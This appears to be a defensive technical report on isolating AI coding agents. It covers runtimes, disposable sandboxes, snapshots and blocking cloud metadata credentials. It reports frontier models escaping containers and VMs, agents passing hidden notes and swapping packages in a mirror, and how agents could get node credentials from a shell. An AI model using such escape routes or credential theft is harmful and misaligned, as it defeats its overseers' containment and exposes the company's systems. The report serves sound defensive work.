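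| Unneeded devices | MicroVMs and other virtual machines | Every display, sound card or USB port adds code to the monitor that the guest can attack |

A host mount is equally dangerous whichever kernel is in use. If an administrator mounts the node's whole disk into a Kata pod, the agent can change the node's files without attacking the virtual machine. Mounting the container engine's control socket in an ordinary container is particularly dangerous, because anyone who can use the socket can start a privileged container on the node.

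Privileged mode comes close to giving the agent root on the host in an ordinary container, but in a Kata pod it mostly gives the agent rights over its own guest, as long as the host's devices aren't passed through to that guest. A team whose tests need Docker might reasonably allow privileged mode in Kata pods, but the team would have to make an exception to the cluster's rule against privileged pods, and somebody could later use that exception for a pod without Kata.

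### How well the boundaries hold

In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a benchmark of container escapes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes, such as privileged mode, writable host mounts or an exposed Docker control interface. None of the models first tested solved tasks in the two hardest categories, but Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, saturated the whole benchmark within about two months of publication. Many of the attempts cost around a dollar.

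The researchers put a known weakness in every container in that benchmark, so the results do not measure the odds of escape from a well-configured one. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026) reports that agents escaped from misconfigured containers, but never from hardened runc containers or gVisor in its tests. The article is sponsored, and its author works for the security company Escape. Its findings are plausible, but a sandbox that survives one set of tests may still contain a flaw that nobody looked for.

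The kernel that containers share has flaws that an attacker could find. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a single automated run that found and confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, each of which let a program with ordinary rights gain full ones. The run also wrote patches for them and cost $1.2 million in total, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. A container's filter puts some flaws of this kind out of reach, but searching for the others has become fairly cheap, and a builder who relies on containers is betting that an attacker won't find one first.

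Ordinary virtual machines have not held up well either. In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a QEMU virtual machine. By his count in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), it succeeded three times, though the first attempt crashed the host. Dinaburg expected crashes, so he started the agent outside the virtual machine and gave it a way to log in. Escape would have been harder for an agent confined from the beginning, because a host crash would have stopped the agent too. The test is therefore good evidence that the model could find and use flaws in this software, but weaker evidence about how often a confined agent would get out.

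Firecracker did better for a while. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs and offered researchers up to $1 million to break them. In October, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai had found a flaw that let code in a microVM read the host's memory, and demonstrated it on Vercel's live service. He also used it to crash one host and take over another on his own machines. Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and there was no sign of a real attack. Antipov (2026), in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root*, notes that Firecracker had withstood a similar test a month earlier.

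The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, not in Firecracker itself. According to OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026), researchers demonstrated a complete breakout from Firecracker in November, using the same flaw to gain root on the host. Yibelo's work relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July incident, for reasoning, while people directed the research and checked the results.

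### Whether a virtual machine is enough

Dinaburg concludes that people should no longer expect a virtual machine alone to contain a sufficiently advanced agent. He argues that a useful virtual machine needs a network, a way to move files in and out and perhaps a display, and each of these adds to the host code that the guest can reach. It is much less safe than it used to be to assume that finding a way out of the virtual machine would take a rare specialist a long time, because anyone with access to a capable model can now have it search for hours. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduces a quotation from Dinaburg with the words "It won't work" in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026).

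Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a broader doubt in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He points to the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in the package mirror. If the agents had been personal assistants and the mirror had been email or Slack, he argues, this would have been everything needed for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine (quoted in Willison, 2026). A perfect virtual machine would not prevent that, because an assistant is supposed to read its owner's email.

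Green is right that stronger isolation cannot solve this problem. The coding agent faces a version of it too, because it reads text from the repository and writes text that other agents may later read. The remedies are to limit what the agent is allowed to reach and to have a person check what it sends out. But these limits only work if the agent cannot rewrite them, so a builder still has to know how far to trust the virtual machine.

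Dinaburg tested QEMU, so one reply is to use a smaller monitor such as Firecracker, which leaves out most of the devices that QEMU can emulate and gives an attacker much less to search. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but that vulnerabilities remained. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* argues that even a small monitor has to emulate devices, and that better models will keep finding bugs in that code. Edera sells a competing product without such a monitor, so it has an interest in the conclusion. PwnEscape is a more serious problem for the smaller-monitor approach. The flaw was in the host's kernel, underneath the monitor, so shrinking Firecracker further would not have helped.

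Another response is to patch quickly. According to Green, OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror in July without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. AI can speed up such repairs, as OpenAI's 948 patches suggest. Each fix helps, because a model cannot break out of a virtual machine that has no exploitable flaw. But Dinaburg updated his host between attempts and the agent still got out, finally by using flaws that had no patch. Patching removes the easy escape routes, but a builder who does it well should still expect an occasional escape by a harder one.

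Dedicated hardware gives an escaped agent less to find. Dinaburg, for example, ran his test on a machine that held nothing important. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of giving an agent access into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with the agent's access. A stronger virtual machine affects the likelihood, whereas an otherwise empty host limits the damage, even when the agent escapes through an unknown flaw. Dedicated hardware does not help if the host has a powerful machine role or an open route to the rest of the cluster.

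The remaining option is to stack several layers, so that an attacker needs more than one flaw to escape. Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox* (2026) describes a design in which a customer's code runs in a container, the container runs in a Firecracker microVM, and a firewall on the host, outside the microVM, checks the traffic. This protects well against a flaw in the container or in Firecracker, but much less well against a flaw in the host's kernel, because the microVM and the firewall both depend on that kernel. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* similarly says that the bug undercuts layered sandboxing.

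Layers of isolation add little protection unless they fail independently. Firecracker's jailer is a second layer against a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, but it doesn't stop an attacker who exploits the host's kernel directly. A network filter on a different machine still works after the host is compromised, which is the advantage of the second network layer in OpenAI's longer-term design.

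Dinaburg's conclusion therefore seems right for an ordinary virtual machine on a host that holds anything valuable, but Schneier's "It won't work" is too strong as general advice. To escape a microVM with few devices, on a patched host that runs nothing else, an attacker must find a rare flaw and gains very little from it. The microVM is also useful against malicious packages, most of which collect whatever credentials they can find and don't attack the virtual machine.

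### A rule for choosing

The choice depends on who wrote the code, who else uses the host and how good the agent is at attacking software. If more than one row of the table applies, the lowest one determines the choice.

| Situation | Minimum runtime |
|---|---|
| People have reviewed all the code, and only their own team's programs share the host | A container with none of the settings listed above |
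| Some of the code is unreviewed | gVisor, on nodes that run only agents |
| Different customers' code shares the host | A microVM with few devices for each customer's task, on a host with protections against timing leaks |
| The agent is good at finding and exploiting flaws | A microVM on a host that holds nothing else of value, with network controls on a different machine |

Agents rarely belong in the first row, because almost any project installs packages that its developers have never read. The second row permits gVisor because its failure would expose only other agents' work for the same company. Amazon accepted a similar risk within each customer's virtual machine in Lambda's original design, but eventually found that design unsatisfactory, partly because containers force a tradeoff between security and compatibility.

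Whether an agent belongs in the last row depends on what it can do, regardless of what its owner has told it to do. OpenAI found that commercial instructions make attacks on infrastructure much rarer, but an instruction planted in a bug report could cause a capable agent to attack anyway. Builders should also place their agents in this row more readily than a year ago. A model that could not complete a difficult escape in March may have a successor that can by May, and few companies redesign their runtime each time they change models.

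The second row applies to the coding agent in this report because the agent installs packages written by strangers. The third row does not apply, because the cluster belongs to one company. The fourth row probably applies, because the agent runs on a current frontier model. Nobody has asked the agent to attack anything, but PwnEscape shows how much a model of this class can contribute to an attack when asked.

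The company should therefore run each task as its own Kata pod, with Firecracker as the monitor if it can manage the extra work with images. It should run these pods on a separate group of nodes reserved for coding agents. If code breaks out of a pod, the only other things on the node are then other agents' tasks and the software the node needs. The company also needs a routine for patching the nodes' kernels within days, because the microVMs depend on them.

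The container keeps its restrictions inside the virtual machine. The agent runs as an ordinary user, without privileged mode or host networking, and with the standard system-call filter. The host shares no directories with it. Its copy of the repository sits on a virtual disk that only its pod uses. The guest has a network card and disks but no display, sound or USB.

If the company cannot get nodes that run virtual machines, it should use gVisor on the same separate group of nodes and accept a somewhat greater risk of escape. The separate nodes matter more in that case, so the company should not drop them to save money. A company that tests models with their safeguards switched off, as OpenAI was doing in July, should not accept this fallback.

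## Creating a fresh runtime for each task and destroying it

A separate kernel makes it harder for malicious code to break out of a microVM, but it doesn't protect later tasks that run in the same microVM. If the coding agent installs a malicious package on Monday and takes another task there on Tuesday, the package can read Tuesday's code too. A company can prevent this by starting every task in a new runtime and destroying it when the task ends, so that an attacker has to get in again for each task.

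### From image to deletion

A runtime starts from a container image, a set of files that includes the shell, the programming languages and the other tools the agent needs. People usually refer to an image by a tag, such as "latest", which can point to a different image later. If the configuration instead gives a digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, the node rejects any image whose contents differ. This protects against swaps like the one OpenAI's agents made in the package mirror's cache. The company still has to rebuild the image when security fixes come out, because pinning a digest also preserves the image's known flaws.

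A program outside the runtime then adds the inputs, which for the coding agent are the task description and a copy of the repository. A copy works better than a shared folder because deleting the runtime also deletes everything the agent changed, apart from what the company chose to export. Docker's microVM sandboxes for coding agents can mount the developer's own folder, which lets the agent edit the developer's files directly. With the clone option, the agent can only read the original and makes its changes in a private copy.

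The runtime needs limits on processor time, memory, disk and total running time, because without them one runaway test can starve the other tasks on the node. Podala Narasimha gives a sample configuration with one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk, though many test suites need more. The clock for the time limit has to run outside the runtime, where the agent can't change it.

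Before the task starts, the company should decide which files it will accept at the end. For the coding agent, these are a test report and a patch containing its changes. A program outside the runtime copies only those two files from the disk.

The runtime must send its logs to outside storage while the task is still running. A log kept only inside the runtime is lost when the runtime is destroyed, and malicious code could edit it before then. Records that the host makes, such as a list of the runtime's network connections, are more reliable because code inside the runtime cannot write to them.

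Finally, the node shuts down the microVM, frees its memory and deletes its virtual disk. It has to do the same after a crash or a timeout, even if someone would like to keep the microVM for debugging, because a failed task is more likely than most to have run something strange.

### How long a runtime should live

A builder can create a new runtime for each command, task, session or user. Keeping a runtime longer saves set-up time and lets more state carry over from earlier work.

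| One runtime per | What carries over | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Only what the builder saves and puts back | The agent loses its installed packages before it can run the tests |
| Task | Files, packages and background programs, until the task ends | A bad package can tamper with the rest of that task |
| Session | The same, across everything a person asks for in one conversation | A file planted by one repository can affect work on the next |
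| User | The same, across weeks of work and all of the user's projects | One compromise exposes every later project |

A coding agent needs the results of its earlier commands, which it would lose if each command ran in a new runtime. The builder could save the working folder after each command and load it into the next runtime. Replacing the runtime would stop programs from running on in the background, but a malicious file planted in the folder would carry over to each new runtime.

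Several people can also end up sharing a runtime meant for one session or one user. If several colleagues talk to an agent in one chat channel, they share a session, and the agent may show one of them a file that another uploaded. A runtime for each user has the same problem when a whole team works through one automation account. Podala Narasimha warns that a sandbox that persists across users lets one session contaminate another. This can happen even if nobody planned to share a runtime. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that Amazon's Lambda reuses a microVM for later requests to the same function, so that it doesn't have to start a new one each time. If that function ran an agent for the public, one customer's files could still be there when the next customer's request arrived.

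A task is the natural lifetime for the coding agent's runtime, because it involves one repository and one request and ends with a pull request. If a reviewer asks for changes the next day, a new runtime can start from the branch that the agent proposed. The agent loses its installed packages and unfinished notes, but everything it gets back from the branch is text that a person can read.

### Agent Sandbox on Kubernetes

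Kubernetes was built mainly to run many identical copies of a program, so it had no convenient way to manage thousands of separate runtimes, each with its own files. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project within Kubernetes, adds a convenient way to do this. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced that Agent Sandbox would officially launch at a conference in Atlanta that November. The project had reached version 1.0.2 by late November 2026.

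Agent Sandbox starts a few pods from an administrator's template and keeps them waiting in a warm pool. When a task arrives, the program in charge makes a claim, and Agent Sandbox gives it a waiting sandbox. That sandbox leaves the pool permanently, and a new one replaces it. The pool avoids the delay of starting a new pod, which *Running Agents on Kubernetes with Agent Sandbox* (Kubernetes, 2026) puts at about a second. The coding tool Crabbox uses this arrangement for disposable runs. According to its *Agent Sandbox Provider*, it claims a sandbox, copies the repository in, runs the command and, by default, deletes the claim.

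Agent Sandbox's *Overview* explains that it leaves isolation to runtimes such as gVisor and Kata. If the template specifies neither, the agent normally gets an ordinary container, so the company should add a cluster rule that rejects such sandboxes, like the one Agent Sandbox documents. Sandboxes made from a template get no service-account token unless the template enables it, which is a safer default than Kubernetes's own. Sandboxes created without a template don't get this protection.

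The project's main purpose conflicts with destroying the runtime after each task. Kubernetes describes an agent as a workspace that may sit idle for hours and should then resume exactly where it left off. Agent Sandbox's *Documentation* lists preserved packages, files and unfinished work among the benefits. This helps an owner who returns to a half-finished job, but it also preserves any malicious package.

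Several defaults also preserve sandboxes or their files. According to Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API*, a sandbox without a shutdown time never expires. Suspending a sandbox ends its pod but keeps its volumes, the disks that hold its saved files. Resuming it attaches those volumes to a new pod. This clears programs in memory and changes to the image's own files, but anything planted in the workspace returns. Even when a shutdown time passes, the default policy for a directly created sandbox deletes the pod but keeps the volumes.

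The restart policy can also prevent a sandbox from being removed. By default, Kubernetes restarts a container whenever it exits. Agent Sandbox warns that this produces "zombie sandboxes". When the work finishes, the container starts again, so the timer that should remove finished sandboxes never begins.

A company can change all of these defaults. For the coding agent, the program that runs the task should delete the claim as soon as it has collected the outputs. The shutdown time and the clean-up timer are there in case that program crashes.

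| Setting | For the coding agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime class | Kata | Gives the task its own kernel |
| Image | Named by digest | Prevents a silent replacement |
| Restart policy | Never | Lets the clean-up timer start when the container exits |
| Clean-up timer | One minute after the container exits | Removes sandboxes whose task ended early |
| Shutdown time | Two hours after the start, with deletion as the policy | Catches everything else |
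| Volumes that outlive the sandbox | None | Leaves planted files nowhere to stay |
| Pool updates | Replace waiting sandboxes when the template changes | By default, sandboxes with the old image keep waiting until a task claims them |

The two hours are an example, and a team with slow tests will need longer. The repository should go into the sandbox after the claim, as in Crabbox. A claim that specifies its own volumes or environment variables (named settings for programs) needs a new sandbox instead of a waiting one.

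A company that wants long conversations with its agents can still use suspended sandboxes, but it should give each one a fixed expiry time. Agent Sandbox has a setting for this but none for limiting idle time, so the company's own software has to detect idle sessions.

### Restoring a machine from a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of a paused machine. Firecracker writes the guest's memory to one file and the state of its virtual hardware to another, and the operator copies the disks separately. A restored microVM continues from where the original stopped. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* reports restores in as little as 4 milliseconds, while preparing a program on Lambda from scratch often took up to a minute. A company could install a project's packages once, take a snapshot and start every later task from it.

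Restoring the same snapshot more than once can repeat values that should be unique. Computers usually generate random numbers from a secret starting value, the seed, so two copies with the same seed can produce the same "random" encryption keys. Some common encryption methods also require a number that never repeats under the same key, and they lose their protection if two copies use the same number with that key. Identifiers can repeat as well, so two tasks might write to the same database record or become impossible to tell apart in the logs.

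According to Firecracker's documentation, each unique value is still used only once if the original microVM stops after the snapshot and a single copy takes over. If the original keeps running alongside a copy, or if two copies start from one snapshot, the documentation describes all the machines that resume as insecure unless something makes their unique values differ again.

Firecracker has since added part of that protection. On each restore, it gives the guest a new random identifier, which Linux uses to reseed its random-number generator. Linux has supported this since version 5.18, or 6.10 for Firecracker guests on ARM processors. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* points out a short gap between the guest resuming and Linux reseeding. The problem lasts longer for programs with their own random-number generators, because the kernel can't reseed those. In early 2026, Babis Chalios of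 Amazon documented a virtual device, VMClock, whose counter has already changed when the guest resumes. A program can check the counter and reseed itself, if it has code to do so and the guest's kernel has the necessary patches.

| What the copies share | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The kernel's random-number state | Delete saved seed files before the snapshot, attach a virtual random-number device, and hold the task back until the kernel has reseeded |
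| Random numbers that programs keep for themselves | Avoid starting such programs before the snapshot |
| The boot identifier, which Linux creates once at start-up | Replace it after restoring, if anything relies on it |
| The time at which the snapshot was taken | Correct the clock, or the guest may accept expired certificates |
| Keys and tokens in memory | Add them only after restoring |

The last precaution matters most for an agent. A token in memory at the time of the snapshot ends up in every copy, and also in a file on disk that may remain after all the copies are destroyed. AWS's *Working with snapshots*, on a Lambda service that starts microVMs this way, tells developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a microVM starts. The service provides a hook that runs the developer's code at that point to replace any that already exist.

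The operator also has to encrypt the snapshot files and verify that they are authentic, because Firecracker loads them without authenticating them. Its built-in checksum detects only accidental damage to the hardware-state file. Anyone who can alter the memory file can alter every machine that starts from it.

Google Cloud's *Manage snapshots* suggests starting several sandboxes from one snapshot so that an agent can try different approaches. If the snapshot is taken mid-task, after the agent has installed a malicious package, every sandbox inherits that package. The company should therefore make its reusable snapshot from the pinned image, before any agent or user has accessed the machine or any credential has been added to it. If the snapshot includes a project's packages, the company is in effect trusting them for every later task, and it should rebuild the snapshot regularly.

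### What survives the runtime

Deleting a runtime removes only what was inside it. The message board in OpenAI's package mirror outlasted the runs that wrote to it, and a build cache that several tasks can write to has the same weakness. One task can store an altered package, and a later task will load it into a clean runtime. The runtimes should have read-only access to such a cache, and a separate trusted process should fill it.

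Disks can also remain after a sandbox is deleted. In an example from Google Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage*, an administrator deletes a sandbox but deliberately leaves its separately created disk, which holds the agent's files, so that a later sandbox can continue the work. After a disposable task, a forgotten disk would preserve files that should have been destroyed. A regular search for disks whose sandbox no longer exists would find it.

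Destroying the runtime doesn't undo messages and requests that the agent has already sent. For example, it doesn't withdraw an email, close a pull request or restore a database that the agent deleted through a cloud provider's interface. Any program that the agent started elsewhere in the cluster also keeps running.

Stolen credentials are the clearest example of harm that outlasts the runtime. Suppose the runtime starts at 12:00 with a new token that is valid for 24 hours, the same lifetime as the storage driver's tokens in the Hugging Face intrusion. At 12:03, a malicious package sends a copy of the token to the package's author. The task ends at 12:10, and the company destroys the runtime along with the copy of the token inside it. The stolen copy still works until 12:00 the next day, 23 hours and 50 minutes after the runtime was destroyed.

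Running the task in five minutes instead of ten would not have stopped the thief. The company has to cancel the token when the task ends, issue one that lasts only minutes, or keep it out of the runtime. Cancelling works only if the service that accepts the token checks for cancellation. It also comes too late if the thief has already used the token to obtain another one, so the company should check how the token was used before closing the incident.

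### Opening what the agent produced

Destroying the runtime doesn't protect the company from the patch and the test report, because the company takes both out to use them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) found that agents in several popular coding tools could get around their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs outside later acted on. A company should therefore treat every output as untrusted.

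The program that collects the outputs should do as little with them as possible. It can check that each one is an ordinary file with the expected name and a reasonable size, then copy it without parsing its contents. It should refuse links, which could make it read another file on its own machine. Unpacking an archive or displaying a report takes more complicated code, which is dangerous to run next to production credentials, as happened on Hugging Face's workers.

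That work belongs in a second isolated environment. For the coding agent, the company starts another fresh runtime with a clean copy of the repository and no credentials, applies the patch and runs the tests again. The new result is more reliable than the agent's own report, which malicious code in the original runtime could have forged. It still isn't conclusive, because the patch may have weakened the tests or added a bad package that also runs in the second runtime. That runtime therefore needs the same limits as the first, and the company should destroy it just as promptly.

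A colleague still has to read the patch before it is merged into the main code. Reading it as plain text on the code host's website is safe. Opening the branch in an editor on a laptop is riskier, because editors and their extensions often run code they find in a project. A reviewer who wants to try the change should also use a disposable runtime. Changes to build scripts, automated workflows, editor settings and the package list need extra care, since each can make a trusted machine run new code.

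The agent's logs and its summary of its work are also outputs. They may contain an instruction that somebody planted in the repository, and another agent could follow it. If the company uses a second agent to review pull requests, that agent should have its own disposable runtime and no permission to merge.

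## Blocking the cloud metadata service

Stolen credentials keep working after the company destroys a runtime, so it is safer if the runtime never holds credentials. On a cloud node, the easiest credentials to steal are often the node's own, which the metadata service gives out on request.

### Why clouds have a metadata service

Software on a rented machine often needs permission to use cloud services. A backup program has to write to the company's cloud storage, for example, and a cluster node has to download container images. Without a metadata service, somebody has to copy a long-lived key onto every machine and replace it by hand. *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* (Amazon Web Services [AWS], 2019) explains that the service removed this work because AWS supplies temporary credentials for the machine's role and replaces them frequently.

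Programs fetch the credentials from a fixed address, 169.254.169.254. This is a link-local address, so it works only from the machine itself. In the original version of the AWS service, a program sends an ordinary web request to this address and gets back the name of the machine's role. A second request with that name returns an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. The program signs its requests to AWS with the keys and token, and fetches new ones before they expire.

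The metadata service doesn't check which program sent a request, so a package the coding agent just installed gets the same response as the backup program.

The AWS service also returns the machine's user data, which is text the operator supplied at launch, often a start-up script. If the script contains a password, the agent can read it even on a machine with no role.

### The Capital One breach

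In March 2019, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied credit card applications from the cloud storage of Capital One, an American bank. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes how Thompson scanned servers that companies rented from Amazon, looking for misconfigured web application firewalls. Such a firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. The misconfigured ones let outside commands reach the server, which ran them and returned the credentials of a cloud role.

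Stealing data from Capital One took three commands, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019). The first obtained credentials for a role whose name included "WAF" (web application firewall). The second used them to list the bank's more than 700 storage folders, and the third copied data from the folders that the role could read. Capital One said the role did not normally list folders, so the firewall apparently had rights it didn't need. The copying began on 22 March, and Capital One learned of it on 17 July from an outsider's email.

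Infosecurity Magazine's *Senators Urge AWS Investigation After Capital One Breach* identifies the metadata service as the source of the credentials, which the other two documents don't specify. Thompson is thought to have reached the service through server-side request forgery, by getting the firewall, which could contact it, to send the request.

According to *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), a Ninth Circuit appeals ruling on the sentence, Thompson stole the personal information of 98 million Americans from Capital One. Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them. Thompson also used some of the credentials to create servers that mined cryptocurrency at the victims' expense.

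Amazon and its critics disagreed about who was to blame. Two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, and Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC* argues that Amazon's competitors had dealt with forged requests years earlier. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports that AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, had already written to Wyden that request forgery "was not the primary factor" and blamed a misconfiguration. Both sides had a point, since the misconfiguration was Capital One's but Amazon's service gave credentials to anyone who could get the machine to send one simple request. A role with narrower permissions would have limited the theft either way.

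Thompson needed a flaw to get that request sent. The coding agent already has a shell on the machine and can send it directly.

### The service on AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

All three big clouds use the same IPv4 address, but they differ in what a request must contain.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 address | fd00:ec2::254, if the operator turns it on | fd20:ce::254, on machines that have only IPv6 | None documented |
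| What the request needs | Version 1: nothing special. Version 2: a session token | The header "Metadata-Flavor: Google" | The header "Metadata: true", and no header showing that a proxy forwarded it |
| Credentials it returns | Temporary keys for the machine role | Access tokens for the machine's service account | Access tokens for the machine's managed identity |

A header is a labelled line that a program adds to a web request. According to Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*, Google's header shows that the program meant to contact the metadata service. The header prevents some accidental and forged requests, but its text is public, so any program on the machine can add it. The "service account" in Google's column is a cloud identity, separate from the service accounts that Kubernetes gives to pods.

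On some machines, Google also offers an encrypted connection to the service that requires a client certificate. This protects against impersonation of the metadata service, but it doesn't keep an agent out, because every process on the machine can read the certificate. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* tells operators to sandbox any process that should not have access.

Microsoft's *Azure Instance Metadata Service* says the metadata service is open to every process on the machine and is not meant to carry sensitive data. But programs get access tokens for the machine's managed identity from the same address, so an operator should treat the service as sensitive.

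Azure has an optional stricter mode called the Metadata Security Protocol. *Introducing Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Shaik, 2025) announced it for general use in November 2025, and *Fortifying security for Ubuntu on Azure with Metadata Security Protocol (MSP)* (Jehudi, 2025) describes it as a switch from open by default to closed by default. A small program on the machine checks each request against a list of approved programs. Microsoft recommends recording which programs use the service for a while, then building the list from that record before enforcing it. Of the three clouds, Azure comes closest to distinguishing the backup program from the malicious package. But the check runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that breaks out and becomes root on the node may be able to interfere with it.

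Azure machines can also reach WireServer, a service that Azure's own software uses, at 168.63.129.16. Microsoft treats its contents as privileged by default, so a company on Azure has to block it too. The same address also handles DNS lookups, so the rule should block only its web ports, 80 and 32526.

### How version 2 of the AWS service works

AWS released version 2 in late 2019. A program now needs a session token before it can read anything:

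1. The program sends a PUT request to the service. PUT is a type of web request that normally uploads something. A header states how long the token should last, from one second to six hours.
2. The service returns a secret token.
3. The program requests the role's credentials with a GET request, the ordinary type for reading a page, and includes the token in a header.
4. The service checks the token and returns the credentials. If the token is wrong, it returns an error.

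The session token only gives access to the metadata service. The credentials it unlocks are the same as in version 1.

These steps stop many forged requests because the attacker usually controls only part of the request. A common flaw lets the attacker choose which address the server reads, but the resulting request is always a GET, never a PUT. AWS also found that the vast majority of misconfigured firewalls like Capital One's don't pass PUT requests. Some proxies do pass them, but they normally add a header with the original sender's address, and the metadata service rejects token requests that contain it.

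AWS also found many flaws that let attackers add their own headers. A fixed header, like Google's or Azure's, doesn't stop those attackers because they know what to write, but they can't know a secret token in advance. The argument is sound, though AWS made it while comparing its design with its competitors'.

None of this stops an agent with a shell, which can send a PUT request, read the token in the reply and include it in the next request, just as Amazon's own software does. AWS's *Access instance metadata for an EC2 instance* lists the commands for this. A malicious package can do the same without involving the model.

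Version 2 is still useful on a cluster that runs agents, because it protects the other machines they can reach. In July, OpenAI's agents made the package mirror fetch internet addresses for them. An agent with no route to its own node's metadata service could try the same method on any service that fetches web pages, and receive the credentials of the machine running that service. Like Thompson, the agent can't run commands on that machine, so the token requirement is a real obstacle. The company should therefore require tokens on all its machines, including those that never run agents.

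According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a machine still accepts version 1 if nothing in the launch settings, account or machine image requires version 2. An administrator can make AWS refuse to launch any machine that would accept version 1, but programs that haven't moved to version 2 will stop getting answers from the metadata service.

### Counting hops

Version 2 also limits how far the token can travel. Every network packet carries a counter, and each machine that forwards the packet subtracts one. If the counter reaches zero, the machine discards the packet. A typical packet starts at 64, but AWS sends the reply containing the session token with a much lower starting value, called the hop limit, which the operator can set from 1 to 64.

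If the limit is 1 and a program running directly on the node requests a token, the reply reaches the node with its counter at 1. The reply doesn't need to go any further, so the program receives the token.

The request may instead come from a container behind a bridge, a virtual switch that connects containers to the node's network. The reply again reaches the node with its counter at 1, but the node has to forward it to the container. The node subtracts one from the counter, gets zero and discards the reply. The container never receives a token, so it can't get the credentials.

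With a hop limit of 2, the node forwards the reply with one hop left, so the container gets its token. A container on the host's network shares the node's connection, so the node doesn't forward anything, and even a limit of 1 doesn't stop the container from getting a token.

| Where the program runs | Hop limit of 1 | Hop limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the node | Gets the token | Gets the token |
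| In a container on the host's network | Gets the token | Gets the token |
| In a container behind a bridge | Reply dropped | Gets the token |
| In a container with its own cloud network interface | Gets the token | Gets the token |

The last row comes from Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025), which reports tests of a hop limit of 1 on Elastic Container Service (ECS), Amazon's orchestrator. ECS can give each task, a group of containers, its own network interface, which AWS recommends for more control over traffic. This interface is only one hop from the metadata service, so the container still got the node's credentials. A separate ECS setting, ECS_AWSVPC_BLOCK_IMDS, blocks the service for these tasks.

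On Amazon's managed Kubernetes, EKS, a hop limit of 1 stops ordinary pods from reaching the metadata service, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking*. The limit also stops the coding agent's Kata pod if it uses the normal pod network, because the node still has to forward the pod's traffic.

Operators can easily lose this protection without noticing. The limit applies only to the reply that carries the token, so it does nothing on a machine that still accepts version 1. The default image can also undo it. AWS's *IMDSv2* explains that machines launched from Amazon Linux 2023 require tokens but have a limit of 2, so that containers can use the service. Using this image unchanged therefore leaves the service open to every container on the node. An account-wide limit of 1 overrides the image, but launch settings override both, and account-wide defaults don't change existing machines,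 so the only reliable check is to query the running nodes.

### The controls, strongest first

The best protection is to give the machine no role, because the service then has no credentials to return. This suits a standalone machine that only runs agents' tasks. The service still returns user data, including any start-up scripts, so the company has to keep secrets out of them.

A Kubernetes node usually needs a role. On EKS, for example, the node uses its role to attach network interfaces and get information about the cluster. The company can limit the role to those permissions, but the credentials are still worth stealing. At Hugging Face, an agent used a node's credentials to authenticate to Kubernetes as the node.

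On AWS, an operator can also turn off a machine's metadata service. This blocks access to the machine's user data, which giving the machine no role doesn't do. It ranks slightly lower than that option because the role still exists, and anyone with permission to change the machine's settings can turn the service back on while the machine is running. It also breaks any software on the node that depends on the service, so it is rarely practical on a cluster.

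For most clusters, the main control is therefore dropping the agent's traffic to the metadata addresses while allowing traffic from the node's own software. The rule has to run on the node or in the cluster's network software, where the agent can't delete it. Latacora explains that AWS's usual network firewalls (security groups and network access control lists) can't block the service because AWS provides it underneath the customer's network.

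The rule has to cover IPv6 as well as IPv4. Administrators often block 169.254.169.254 but forget the IPv6 address, which leaves the metadata service reachable if someone enables its IPv6 endpoint. A Kubernetes network policy can express the rule, but Kubernetes accepts a policy even when the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it, so the company should try to reach both addresses from inside a runtime before relying on the policy. Pods on the host's network often escape these policies, so the cluster should also deny host networking to any pod that runs an agent.

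A hop limit of 1 is the next strongest control. It is a good backup if somebody deletes the network policy by mistake, but whether it works depends on how the container connects to the network. The token requirement is the weakest control against an agent, which can meet it with just a shell.

| Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| No role on the machine | The agent can read secrets in user data |
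| Metadata service turned off | Somebody turns it back on |
| Traffic dropped outside the runtime, on IPv4 and IPv6 | The rule misses an address, or a pod uses the host's network |
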